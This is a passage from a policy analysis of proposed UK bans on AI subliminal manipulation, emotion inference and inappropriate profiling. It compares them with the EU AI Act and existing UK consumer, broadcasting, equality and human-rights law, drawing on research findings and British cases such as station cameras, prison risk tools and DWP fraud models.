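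These studies also cannot show significant harm, the last element of the EU ban. They used fictitious funds and supplements and small sums, because causing participants significant harm would be unethical. Evidence of such harm will have to come from real cases.

Warnings may help. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a general warning gave some protection to randomly chosen participants who read it before a chatbot tried to change their views. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes a trial of an interface that labels manipulative tactics during the conversation. These remedies suit tactics that people can notice once someone points them out. Labelling a message as AI-generated seems to help less. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that earlier research has not found that such labels make messages less persuasive.

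### What UK law already forbids

UK broadcasting law has long contained a ban like the one the committee wants. The Communications Act 2003 requires Ofcom to set standards against techniques that influence viewers or listeners "without their being aware, or fully aware, of what has occurred", and nobody has to prove harm. The Act also forbids subliminal advertising in on-demand programme services. EU media law has a similar rule against subliminal techniques in commercial communications, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*. These rules apply to particular media, which usually don't include websites, games or chatbots.

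Consumer law fills part of the gap. Since April 2025 the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has prohibited traders from using misleading or aggressive practices that are likely to change an average consumer's decision about a purchase. It also lists practices that are always unfair, such as pressing for an immediate decision by falsely claiming that an offer will last only a very short time. A British shop using the laptop chatbot that fell outside the EU's AI ban would therefore breach consumer law, whether or not anyone suffered significant harm. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine firms up to 10% of their global turnover without going to court first. The European Commission acknowledges that EU consumer law also lacks the AI Act's harm threshold.

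But consumer law applies only when there is a trader and a decision about a product, so it does not cover a chatbot that changes someone's vote or encourages self-harm. Encouraging suicide or serious self-harm is a crime only if a person intends to encourage it, so the offences do not cover a developer whose chatbot does so by accident. The UK's advertising code for non-broadcast media does not apply to advertisements that mainly aim to influence voters. Data protection law requires firms to use personal data fairly, which would help against a chatbot that exploits a customer's private history, but much less against one that persuades everybody with the same large volume of claims.

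### Freedom of thought

The best human rights argument for a ban comes from Article 9 of the European Convention, because the freedom to hold a thought cannot be balanced against other interests. If subliminal influence interferes with that freedom, it would be incompatible with human rights in the sense that the committee needs.

The argument has some support. In a 2021 report, Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, listed protection against impermissible alteration of one's thoughts as part of freedom of thought. To judge what is impermissible, he suggested considering consent, concealment, imbalances of power and harm. The Strasbourg court has said little about technology here, but it has separated persuasion from improper pressure in religious cases. In *Kokkinakis v Greece* (1993), it found that Greece had violated Article 9 by convicting a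 Jehovah's Witness who had discussed his faith with a neighbour. The court distinguished bearing witness to one's faith from "improper proselytism", which could include pressure on people in distress or even brainwashing. In *Larissis v Greece* (1998), it allowed Greece to punish air force officers for trying to convert men under their command, partly because the men could not easily walk away.

An absolute right cannot cover every influence that people fail to notice, because that would include slow music in supermarkets. It fits best where the stimulus gives the person nothing to consider and no chance to refuse, as with a flashed image. A long message full of facts does not meet that description, even if it is very persuasive. Campaigners and charities also have a right to freedom of expression under Article 10, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap, capable persuasion could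 help small groups compete with richer ones. Consent matters even for stimuli like flashed images. A smoker who chooses subliminal therapy is using her freedom of thought, and a ban with no exceptions would take that choice away.

### Too narrow or too vague

Critics can object that, read strictly, the ban would hardly matter, because the known effects are weak and companies have little reason to flash hidden logos when ordinary text works so well. Supporters can reply that banning something nobody needs does almost no harm, and that a ban is easier to pass before an industry depends on the practice. Parliament banned subliminal television without waiting for proof that it works. These arguments are a fair defence of a modest rule, but they hardly justify placing subliminal techniques near the top of a list of the most dangerous uses of AI.

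The opposite complaint about the wider reading is that a company could struggle to tell in advance whether its recommendations were lawful. The Future of Privacy Forum finds that the EU ban has a high threshold with some highly subjective elements, and doubts that anyone could easily apply a test that extends to how people form values and opinions. Supporters can reply that British regulators and courts have used the "average consumer" standard in consumer law since 2008. That experience is encouraging, but it is much harder to decide whether months of conversation changed someone's politics than whether a false discount changed a purchase.

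A British Bill could extend the broadcasting rule to AI systems, with an exception for informed consent. That would be fairly clear and would not require proof of harm, but it would miss nearly all the influence that the recent experiments measured. To cover more of it, the Bill would also have to ban manipulation and deception, probably with a harm threshold like the EU's so that ordinary advertising stayed legal. However, under the Commission's guidelines, a provider's precautions help to determine whether the EU ban applies, so a ban on that model would not be as absolute as the committee wants.

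## Inferring people's emotions

Emotion inference is the use of AI to judge what someone feels from their face, voice, body, behaviour or words. The EU AI Act forbids some uses of it at work and in education. The committee's recommendation, as Rijo quotes it, covers "emotional inference" without limits on place or purpose. Whether such a broad ban makes sense depends on how well these systems work and how they affect people when they do work.

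### From a signal to a label

To build software that detects anger in phone calls, engineers collect recordings, cut them into short clips and turn each clip into numbers. Older programs measured qualities such as pitch, loudness and pace. Newer ones mostly use a large neural network that has already learned which patterns matter from many hours of speech, often with another network to process a transcript. The engineers also need an emotion label for each clip, so they ask listeners to pick one from a list or hire actors to sound angry. They then train the model until its outputs match the labels. On a new call, the model gives each emotion a score and the software reports the one with the highest.

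Software that infers emotions from faces works in much the same way. It may measure the movement of particular muscles, such as those that raise the inner brow, or learn directly from the image. Multimodal models, which accept pictures and sound as well as text, need no special training for the task. A user can show the model a photograph of someone and ask what that person feels.

Designers choose which emotions a system can identify. *Lessons Learnt* (2025), a study of training methods for speech systems, used data with eight categories: anger, contempt, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and neutral. Other systems place a person on scales, such as valence (from unpleasant to pleasant) and activation (from calm to excited). According to *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* (2026), most speech systems are developed using controlled recordings, often with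 actors, and perform much worse on spontaneous speech.

The software learns which labels were given to similar faces or voices in the past. It does not measure feelings, so anyone who sells it as an emotion detector is assuming that outward signs reliably show inner states.

### The dispute over faces

Microsoft once made that assumption openly, telling customers that people everywhere communicate emotions such as anger and contempt through particular facial expressions. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, compared this common view with the research. They explained that a detector needs a scowl to be both a reliable sign of anger, meaning that angry people usually scowl, and a specific one, meaning that people seldom scowl when they are not angry.

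To assess how reliably emotions produce the expected facial expressions, the review drew on a meta-analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants. In a typical experiment, researchers exposed people to something meant to evoke an emotion and recorded their facial movements. The expected expression appeared in about 19% of emotional episodes, and in no more than 25% for any one emotion. Studies outside the laboratory gave similar results. Of 55 judo fighters who had just won a match, only eight showed the broad, eye-wrinkling smile that psychologists associate with genuine happiness, and all eight were interacting with someone at the time.

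Specificity is largely unknown, because few studies report how often an expression appears without the emotion. This matters because false alarms can outnumber correct flags. Suppose a supermarket's camera checks its staff 1,000 times, and the person is angry in 50 of those checks. If angry people scowl 19% of the time, the camera catches about ten of the 50. If people who aren't angry scowl 5% of the time (an invented figure), perhaps because they are concentrating, the camera also wrongly flags about 48 of the other 950 checks, so about five out of six flags are wrong.

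Barrett and colleagues also found that people who pose an emotion on request make the expected face more consistently than people who actually feel it, so a system trained on posed pictures partly learns stereotypes. The same expression can also mean different things in different cultures. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea see the wide-eyed gasp that Western researchers call fear as threatening.

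Other researchers see more regularity. In a 2021 paper in *Nature*, Alan Cowen and colleagues used a neural network to study six million videos from 144 countries, and found that 16 kinds of facial expression tended to appear in similar situations across the world. This is good evidence that expressions are not arbitrary. But the study matched faces to situations, such as weddings and fireworks, and had no data on what anyone felt. Barrett and colleagues agree that expressions have meaning, but argue that it depends too much on context for anyone to infer a feeling from an expression.

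### Newer systems and whose judgement counts

AI has improved a lot since 2019, but its results on emotions are uneven. *MEDUSA* (2025) describes the winning entry in a 2025 contest to classify natural speech from podcasts. The system combined 14 neural networks and picked the right emotion out of eight 43% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. On a seemingly easier test from the same contest, a system in *Lessons Learnt* was right about 60% of the time. But it scored only 0.355 out of 1 on a measure that gives every emotion equal weight, because it did poorly on the rarer emotions.

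Multimodal models show a similar pattern with faces. In *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), four models labelled more than 60% of the pictures correctly. Most models recognised happiness over 80% of the time, but almost all failed on contempt, though Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got about 20% right. These models are more than a year old, and their successors may well do better.

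But even a stronger model has to learn from someone's judgment of the correct emotion. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) tested speech models trained on observers' labels against what the speakers reported feeling. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the models scored about 0 for activation (how energised the speaker felt) and about 0.3 for valence (how positive or negative the feeling was). The models had learned how speakers sound to others, which revealed little about how the speakers felt.

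*I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026) found a smaller gap when a model that processes images and text described people working with a robot. Its descriptions had a similarity of 0.860 to human onlookers' descriptions, but 0.693 to the participants' own reports. The participants reported afterwards, so faulty memory may explain part of the difference.

Observers often disagree about what a person is feeling. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Mandarin Spine Clinic Consultations* (2026), human listeners labelled recordings of 65 patients and relatives. Their agreement was 0.76 for happiness, 0.08 for fear and 0.01 for surprise, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance. A model can hardly learn to recognise fear from labels that people disagree on this much.

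An emotion recognition model's score can change considerably depending on whose judgement of the emotion it is tested against. In *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026), the best model for the emotions that speakers were trying to express scored 0.825, while the best model for the emotions that listeners heard scored 0.746. An employer who reads that a product is 80% accurate should therefore ask whose judgement it agrees with 80% of the time, since it may not be the employee's.

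### Bias

In 2018 Lauren Rhue ran photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial services, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API. Both attributed more negative emotions to Black players than to white players, as *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) recounts in its analysis of AI incidents. Face++ rated Black players as angrier than white players even when both were smiling equally. Microsoft withdrew emotion recognition from general sale in 2022, partly because experts do not agree on what emotions are.

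Human labels are one likely source of such bias. *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (2025) cites research in which people were more likely to see Black children than white children as angry. If people with that tendency label the training pictures, the model will learn it.

Language models may have learned similar stereotypes from text. *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models* (2025) tested how well Meta's Llama identified emotions in written scenarios while playing people of different races, incomes and genders. It did worse when playing members of under-represented groups, and worst as a Black woman on a low income. Because Llama was playing characters, the experiment shows the model's assumptions, but not how often it would misread a real Black woman's emotions.

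### The case for the technology

The best uses involve people who want the system to recognise their emotions. Someone with depression might agree to let an app analyse their voice between appointments, so that a clinician notices if they get worse. El-Tawil and colleagues found some evidence that this could work. When people spoke about something that mattered to them personally, agreement between the models' readings and the speakers' own reports of valence rose to between 0.6 and 0.8. A clinic could also check the readings against what each patient says, and stop relying on them for patients whose voices are hard to read.

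Safety is another reason. A robot that hands heavy parts to a worker should probably stop if the worker looks frightened, even if it sometimes misreads the worker, since an unnecessary pause does little harm. Defenders can add that interviewers, teachers and managers judge people's feelings all the time, with biases of their own, and that software is at least easier to test.

These are good arguments against a ban with no exceptions, but they give much weaker support to an employer who wants to know which staff are unhappy. An employee could miss a promotion because of a false alarm, and may be in no position to refuse the monitoring. The finding about personally important speech also weakens the employer's case, because if a system is most accurate when people talk about what matters most to them, it is also most intrusive then. A job applicant describing a family illness has good reason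 to object to that, even if a patient may welcome it.

In 2021 the free expression charity Article 19 called for a ban on designing, selling and deploying emotion recognition (Global Government Forum, *Emotion recognition tech fundamentally flawed, says human rights charity*, 2021). Vidushi Marda, who co-wrote Article 19's report, said that the technology had no ethical uses and argued that it conflicts with dignity, privacy, freedom of opinion and the right not to incriminate oneself. These objections are strong when police assess a suspect's face, but much weaker when a patient has chosen the system and can turn it off.

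### British trials and the regulator's position

The best-documented British case involves railway passengers. Eight stations, including London Euston and Manchester Piccadilly, tried AI software on their cameras over about two years, according to Big Brother Watch's *UK train stations trialled Amazon emotion detection that could feed you adverts* (2024). Much of the trial was about safety, such as detecting people on the tracks and overcrowded platforms. But documents that the campaign group obtained also described a camera near each station's ticket barriers that took a picture every second while people crossed a virtual line. Amazon's Rekognition software then analysed the pictures for age, gender and emotion. DailyAI's *AI-powered cameras spark privacy concerns as usage grows* reported that the documents suggested using the emotion readings to measure customer satisfaction.

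Network Rail, which runs the railway infrastructure, disputes part of this. A spokesperson said no analysis of emotions took place and analysis of age and gender had ended, according to The Independent's *Network Rail denies using AI cameras to detect passengers’ emotions*. Gregory Butler, whose company Purple Transform worked on the trials, told WIRED the emotion feature was discontinued during the tests and no images were stored while it was active, Security Today reported. The two accounts seem to conflict, since Butler's implies that the feature was on for a time. Big Brother Watch complained to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator.

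Much less is public about emotion inference in British workplaces. Vendors sell software that scores the tone of calls, but private employers do not have to publish a list of the systems they use, so outsiders cannot easily tell how common it is.

The ICO has been sceptical of emotion analysis for years. In October 2022 it warned organisations about the technology, as Biometric Update reported. Stephen Bonner, then deputy commissioner, said such products might not work yet and might never work. In its 2025 strategy on AI and biometrics, the ICO again treated emotion inference as a risk to watch. Neither the warning nor the strategy bans the technology. Data protection law applies whenever a system handles personal data, but its extra protection for biometric data mainly covers data used to identify people. A camera system can infer a passenger's mood without identifying them, and the Tony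 Blair Institute also distinguishes between the two.

At a session of the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026, Alex Sobel asked William Malcolm, an executive director at the ICO, whether anyone in the UK regulates biometric technology that infers people's "inner emotional states". Sobel asked about AI agents at the same time, and Malcolm answered only that question. Earlier in the session, Malcolm had said that the ICO could act on harms that involve personal data but could not veto new products. An organisation that wants to try emotion recognition in Britain therefore has to assess the risks and justify its use of the data, but does not need anyone's permission.

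### What Article 5(1)(f) prohibits

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act has prohibited supplying or using AI to infer people's emotions at work or in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* notes that the European Commission's guidelines set out four conditions that must all be met for the prohibition to apply.

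The Act's preamble gives scientific reasons for the ban: emotion recognition has limited reliability, lacks specificity and does not generalise well. Barrett and colleagues had used the same criteria five years earlier. The preamble adds that employees and students have less power than the organisations that watch them. Doubts about the science alone would not easily explain why a shop may use the same software on its customers.

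The Commission reads "workplace" broadly, so the ban covers recruitment, probation, and video calls between people working from home and in the office. The prohibited examples in HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* include supermarket cameras that track whether employees are happy. The education examples in *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, include systems that monitor the attention of students or teachers.

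The Commission limits the ban to systems that infer emotions from biometric data. The article does not mention such data, but the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system does. The law firm CMS notes that this limit excludes software that infers emotions from written text. The ban can still cover software that infers them from how a person types, because the Commission treats typing rhythm as biometric. Pain and fatigue are physical states rather than emotions, so a system may check whether a pilot is too tired to fly.

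The exceptions are narrow. The Commission accepts emotion recognition as part of medical treatment, but not to monitor stress or burnout among staff in general. The safety exception covers only protecting life and health, so an employer cannot use it to look for employees whose nervousness might suggest theft.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* stresses that emotion recognition remains lawful in many settings outside work and school. The Act generally classes these systems as high-risk, and deployers must usually tell people that a system is analysing them. The British station cameras would probably have been classed as high-risk, because passengers are neither at work nor at school. The EU ban would have applied only if the cameras had also analysed the faces of station staff.

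### A call centre under both rules

An insurer buys software that scores the voices on its calls for anger and distress. It wants to identify staff who lose patience and pass upset customers to more experienced colleagues.

Scoring the staff is illegal in the EU. The Commission's examples of prohibited practices include a system that tracks call-centre employees' emotions by webcam and voice. The insurer could not justify such a system by citing concern about stress, since general well-being does not count as a medical reason. However, it may use the software to train staff if the results do not go to the people responsible for human resources, as HRD reports. The law firm Wiggin describes a similar exception for the call-centre example.

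Scoring the customers is legal if the insurer follows the rules for high-risk systems and tells callers about it. Both voices are on the same call, so the insurer has to separate them and make sure the software analyses only the customer's. The insurer might then rank employees by how angry their callers sounded. Article 5(1)(f), read literally, does not forbid this, because the inference is about the customer. The ranking could still be unfair, since the person who handles rejected claims will get the angriest callers.

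The insurer could also transcribe the calls and look for signs of anger in the words its employees used. The Commission interprets the ban as not covering text, although the Act's separate high-risk rules on monitoring workers would probably apply. An employee might therefore lose a bonus because the insurer inferred anger from a transcript, even though inferring it from the recording would have been illegal.

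The committee's wording would bar the insurer from scoring staff or customers, whether from sound or text, and from offering the software as voluntary training. This would close the gaps in the EU rule and protect callers, who often don't know that software is assessing their mood. It would also stop the insurer from using the software to spot a recently bereaved caller who is struggling to get through the conversation and transfer them to someone trained to help.

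### Text and chatbots

Read literally, the committee's wording would make it illegal for a shop to use software to sort its reviews into satisfied and angry ones, an ordinary practice that in a sense infers emotions. Many reviews show anger without stating it, so the software has to infer it, even if other reviews state it outright ("I am furious") or only give an opinion of a product, such as a kettle.

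The committee may well have meant only emotion inference from biometric data. Sobel's question was about biometric technology, and Michael Birtwistle's evidence on emotion reading was about systems that analyse people's bodies. But the committee lists biometric data separately, which suggests that emotional inference goes beyond it. The separate listing could also mean that the committee wanted to ban biometric emotion inference in all cases and other biometric uses only when they are inappropriate.

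Chatbots make the literal reading even harder to accept. General-purpose models learn to recognise feelings as they learn language. In *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models*, Llama put 87% of written scenarios into the right one of six broad emotion groups, but identified the exact emotion, out of 135, only 15% of the time. If a user writes that there is no point in going on, a good chatbot should recognise despair and suggest a helpline. A ban on all emotional inference would make that response unlawful.

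The same ability lets a companion app work out that a user is lonely and exploit this to keep them talking. Removing the ability from the model would be impractical, so a Bill would have to distinguish between uses. It could restrict only inference from biometric signals, as the EU does. That would still allow the analysis of helpline messages, but it would also allow the insurer to judge its staff by their transcripts. The Bill could instead forbid organisations from using inferred emotions to make decisions about people. That would cover the transcripts, but not station cameras that measure a crowd's general satisfaction. To cover both, the Bill would need a rule on cameras and microphones as well as a rule on decisions, with an exception for patients and others who freely agree.

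## Inappropriate profiling

A rule on how organisations make decisions about people would cover much more than emotions. Prisons, police forces, benefit offices and employers use software to estimate what people are likely to do, and treat them accordingly. The committee would ban such profiling only when it is "inappropriate", a description that nearly everyone who runs such a system would reject for their own.

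### How a risk score is built

The prison and probation services of England and Wales have scored offenders by computer for more than twenty years. One of their tools, the Offender Group Reconviction Scale, estimates how likely a person is to reoffend within one year and within two years. According to Statewatch, a group that monitors civil liberties in Europe, staff enter the person's gender, type of offence, number of previous sanctions, and age at the first sanction and at the current conviction.

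To build a score like this, analysts take the records of people convicted some years ago and look up who was convicted again. In logistic regression, a very common method, a computer finds the weight for each item that makes the formula fit those outcomes best. For a new offender, it multiplies each item by its weight, adds everything up to get a total, z, and turns z into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

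If each previous sanction added 0.2 (an invented figure), ten sanctions would raise someone's total from −3 to −1, and their probability from about 5% to about 27%.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights describes machine learning as software that finds patterns in existing data and applies them to new data to make predictions. Logistic regression fits that description, even though a person could work out the formula by hand.

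The formula is based on convictions, since nobody has a record of every offence. Suppose two men carry cannabis equally often, but one lives where officers search more people. He has three convictions and the other man has none, so he gets the higher score. Officers will probably keep searching people in his street, so he is also more likely to be convicted in future. The formula therefore looks accurate when analysts test it against later convictions. This usual check cannot reveal the bias, because later convictions depend on the same policing that produced the bias.

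Kristian Lum and William Isaac showed the effect in 2016 by running a predictive policing algorithm on drug crime records from Oakland, California. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although survey data suggested the two groups used drugs at similar rates. The study was a simulation, so it does not show what officers would have done with the forecasts.

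Welfare scores can have the same fault. If a benefits office trains its software on the claims that officials chose to investigate, the software learns about where they looked for fraud but not about the fraud they missed. Investigating a random sample of claims would help, but it would bother many people whom nobody suspects.

### Why most flags are wrong

Serious crimes are rare even among people with criminal records, which limits how well any score can predict them. *Risk of Serious Violence of those already known to the Probation Service* (Setchi, Madgwick and colleagues, 2025), a Ministry of Justice study, found that 4.2% of 274,811 people with convictions were convicted of serious violence over nine years.

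In a group of 10,000 such people, 420 would later get a conviction of this kind. A hypothetical tool flags 70% of those 420 and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. Both rates are invented and fairly generous to the tool.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later convicted of serious violence | 294 | 126 | 420 |
| Not convicted | 958 | 8,622 | 9,580 |
| Total | 1,252 | 8,748 | 10,000 |

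Of the 1,252 flags, 294 (23%) are correct. Among the women in the study, 1.9% had such a conviction, and 12% of the same tool's flags on women would be correct. To make half of the flags in the table correct without missing more offenders, the tool's false alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 3%. Its operators could reduce false alarms by flagging only the highest scores, but they would then miss more of the 420 offenders.

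The score may still be useful. A flagged person in this example is more than five times as likely to be convicted as the average person in the group, so a probation officer with limited time has good reason to see flagged people more often. Keeping all 1,252 in prison because of what 294 of them would do is much harder to defend. Setchi and colleagues themselves stress that nobody can predict such an offence with high certainty. Javier Ruiz Diaz of Amnesty International UK told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that authorities tend to overlook this uncertainty in practice, and stop people or cut their benefits as if a probable outcome were certain.

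### Profiling prisoners

The Offender Assessment System (OASys) combines several risk scores with an assessor's findings on matters such as housing, money, drugs, relationships and attitudes. Staff completed 9,420 assessments in one week of January 2025. Statewatch reports that the results inform decisions on bail, sentencing, the type of prison and access to courses.

Another tool, the Digital Categorisation Service, recommends a security category for each new prisoner, and staff can confirm or override the recommendation. It uses figures from the Violence in Prisons Estimator, which forecasts how often each prisoner will be involved in violence over the next year. The Prison Reform Trust (2025), a charity, told the committee that the estimator supports around 50,000 categorisation decisions and 83,000 recategorisation decisions a year. Peter Dawson explained at an earlier UK Parliament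 hearing that the categories reflect how hard it should be to escape from a prison or cause trouble in it, and that staff review them so that nobody stays in more secure conditions than necessary.

The evidence behind the committee's complaint of racial disparity in the categorisation tool is suggestive but thin. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Prisoner risk algorithm could program in racism* (2019) analysed an official evaluation of the tool's first trial. The tool raised the risk category of 5 out of 32 non-white prisoners (16%) and 16 out of 230 white prisoners (7%). If three of the five non-white prisoners had kept their old category, the gap would have disappeared. More worryingly, the evaluation warned that the tool relies on intelligence reports, which staff may file more often on minority prisoners because of racial bias in prisons.

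The prison service's later equality analysis found that the tool did not appear to have caused a small increase in disproportionate outcomes, but had not reduced the disproportion either. The Prison Reform Trust considers this a poor test. If the intelligence reports are biased, a tool can pass that bias on without adding any of its own. Prisoners also have no effective way to challenge the reports.

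The evidence on OASys is firmer. An official 2015 evaluation found that its predictions were less accurate for Asian, Black and mixed-ethnicity offenders than for white ones, and that offenders as a whole reoffended significantly less often than OASys predicted. Staff therefore have less reason to trust minority offenders' scores, though lower accuracy does not prove that those scores are too high. Prisoners also told Statewatch that assessors had listed the wrong offences or called them gang members without evidence, and that getting the record corrected was almost impossible.

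In Computer Weekly's *UK MoJ crime prediction algorithms raise serious concerns*, a ministry spokesperson said that OASys does not use ethnicity as a direct predictor, that staff verify the information and that people whose complaints fail can write to an ombudsman. The first point is a weak defence, because other data, such as a postcode, can stand in for ethnicity. A better defence is that research from over 30 countries, cited by Setchi and colleagues, suggests that structured tools predict violent reoffending better than professional judgement alone. If Parliament banned the scores, somebody would still have to decide who goes to a high-security prison, and would probably decide less consistently.

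### The homicide research

The ministry's most notorious profiling project has not produced a working system. In 2025 Statewatch published documents about what the ministry then called the Homicide Prediction Project. An agreement with Greater Manchester Police covered data on 100,000 to 500,000 people, including victims, witnesses and missing people. The ministry expected "health markers", such as data on addiction, self-harm and disability, to have significant predictive power. The documents also mentioned "future operationalisation", which is hard to reconcile with pure research.

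The ministry told Computer Weekly that it had used data only on people with at least one conviction and would not develop a specific predictive tool for operational use. The published study supports the first claim, since everyone in it had a conviction and a completed risk assessment. But the agreement allowed the force to share the age at which a person first became a victim of crime, including domestic violence, so a convicted person's history as a victim could have been used as evidence of the danger they posed.

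Setchi and colleagues assembled more than 1,500 variables from six sources, cut them to 142 and compared three kinds of model. Adding data on incidents in custody and better summaries of criminal history improved the predictions. Adding records from two local police forces did not significantly improve the predictions, but those records covered less than 9% of the people in the study, too few to test many of the hypotheses.

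Proportionality requires a public body to show that an intrusion helps to achieve its aim. On this evidence, the ministry would struggle to justify routine access to local police files for its own scores. But the study also found that the two forces had rich data of their own, and it encouraged work on local police predictors with safeguards against bias.

### Predictive policing

Police use tools that forecast where crime will happen or who will commit it. Amnesty International UK's *Automated Racism* (February 2025) found that at least 33 British forces had used such tools, 32 of them for forecasts about places and 11 for forecasts about individuals. Amnesty concluded that the tools lead officers back to areas and communities they already police heavily, and called for a ban. According to Computer Weekly's *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems* (2026), Amnesty has since gone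 further, arguing that AI-driven risk profiling is discriminatory and may produce misleading results that violate international human rights law.

The National Police Chiefs' Council replied to the 2025 report that the public would expect officers to concentrate on the areas with the most reported crime. That is reasonable for burglary, which victims usually report, but less convincing for drug possession, which is mostly recorded when an officer searches someone. The benefits are also uncertain. Kent Police found it hard to show that PredPol, a well-known American system, reduced crime, and gave it up in 2018 after about five years.

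From 2016 to 2021, Durham Constabulary used its Harm Assessment Risk Tool to predict whether someone under arrest would commit a serious offence. The tool combined the results of many decision trees into a score, which officers took into account when choosing between prosecution and a rehabilitation programme. Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that postcode carried significant weight, so where people lived could affect whether they were prosecuted. Durham defended the tool on the grounds that it only advised officers and that the programme gave people a way to avoid prosecution. However, the tool's advice may have kept some people off the programme because of their address.

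West Midlands Police is testing two scores of its own, one for the harm linked to a person's current offending and another for the likelihood that minor offending will escalate. An independent ethics committee has reviewed both and publishes its papers. The force was not using either score in its operations when Setchi and colleagues wrote.

### Benefit fraud

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses algorithms to choose which benefit claims its staff should review. Carlo told the committee that one of them had wrongly flagged 200,000 people. The number comes from a 2024 investigation into housing benefit, which found that about two-thirds of the claims the system had rated high-risk over three years were legitimate.

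One correct flag in three is better than the violence tool in the worked example could achieve, mainly because errors in benefit claims are much more common than serious violence. A wrong flag also usually does less harm, perhaps only taking up an afternoon while the claimant finds documents. But the department had expected a better rate, because nearly two-thirds of the claims flagged in its pilot contained errors. Even an afternoon's paperwork is a lot of intrusion to justify when it affects 200,000 people.

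Another DWP model looks for fraud in requests for advance payments of universal credit, the main working-age benefit. An internal analysis, made public in December 2024, found that the model's outcomes differed significantly by age, disability, marital status and nationality. It had not yet examined race. The department said it had no immediate concerns about discrimination, partly because a member of staff always makes the final decision. That means the model can't refuse a payment by itself, but many of the complaints are about who gets investigated, and an investigation can delay payment even for claimants who are later cleared.

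In its submission, Privacy International called the evidence of bias troubling and noted that a disability group had taken legal action. The charity was also concerned about DWP plans to scan millions of bank accounts. Some checks of this kind, such as a search for claimants whose savings exceed the legal limit, apply a rule that claimants can look up. A fraud risk score, by contrast, may penalise them for resembling people who committed fraud.

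### Workers flagged for discipline

The committee's summary mentions AI that flags workers for disciplinary action "without reasonable cause", but names no employer. Alex Pirlot de Corbion of Privacy International told members that gig economy companies use algorithms to rate workers, set their pay and decide whether to give them jobs. The scale of this practice is unknown, as it is for emotion inference at work. Monitoring workers' emotions is one source of these ratings, but records of speed, location and cancelled jobs are easier to collect.

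In one well-documented dispute involving British workers, Uber closed the accounts of several drivers whom its software had flagged for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement was little more than symbolic and treated the decisions as fully automated. The drivers won under ordinary data protection law, but only after years of litigation that few couriers or drivers could afford.

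### What the EU ban leaves lawful

Article 5(1)(c) of the EU AI Act prohibits what people usually call social scoring. It applies to AI that evaluates or classifies people over a period of time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to unfavourable treatment in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to unfavourable treatment that is "unjustified or disproportionate" to the behaviour or its gravity. The European Commission's guidelines give the example of a local authority that scores residents' trustworthiness and marks them down for late library books or putting rubbish out on the wrong day.

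Article 5(1)(d) prohibits AI that assesses the risk of a person committing a crime "based solely on" profiling or on an assessment of personality traits. The Act's preamble mentions characteristics such as nationality, number of children, level of debt and type of car. The ban does not apply to AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. The ban generally does not cover forecasts about places, so most of the British forces in Amnesty's report could have continued to map predicted crime under it.

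If the French prison service adopted OASys, it would argue that the system's predictions do not rest "solely" on profiling. OASys relies largely on profiling to predict whether individuals will commit crimes, but it also draws on convictions, which are verifiable facts, and on an assessor's judgement.

A prisoner would probably still lose, though their lawyer could fairly argue that an old burglary is not directly linked to an assault that has not happened yet, and that the exception was written for investigations. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes tools that law enforcement authorities use to assess the risk of reoffending "not solely" by profiling, so the EU's legislators evidently expected such tools to remain in use under the high-risk rules.

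The ban on social scoring would not help the prisoner much either. OASys considers his friends, his housing and how he manages money, but the prison service would say that these predict reoffending and that public safety justifies a stricter regime. To show that the treatment is "unjustified", he would have to argue that his debts should not affect his security category. He could make almost the same argument under Article 8 of the European Convention, without an AI Act.

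The ban would matter more if a police force used health and victim records to score members of the public for their risk of killing someone, and acted on the score alone. No British authority is known to do this.

### What UK law already limits

Under the Equality Act 2010, a rule that looks neutral is indirect discrimination if it puts people who share a characteristic such as race or disability at a particular disadvantage, unless the organisation can show that it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A policing tool that uses postcodes could well fail that test. Public bodies must also have due regard to equality when they adopt a system and while they use it. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had not done enough to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased. The same year, the Home Office withdrew an algorithm that sorted visa applicants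 partly by nationality, after campaigners took the department to court.

Both challenges started with someone who knew about the system. Under the Equality Act, an organisation has to disprove discrimination once the claimant has produced enough evidence to suggest it, but a claimant who cannot see how a score works may be unable to produce that evidence. *Written evidence (RAI0087) submitted to the Joint Committee on Human Rights* proposes a reverse burden of proof for victims of algorithmic discrimination. If that applied from the start of a claim, the DWP would have to explain its model before a claimant had to prove anything about it.

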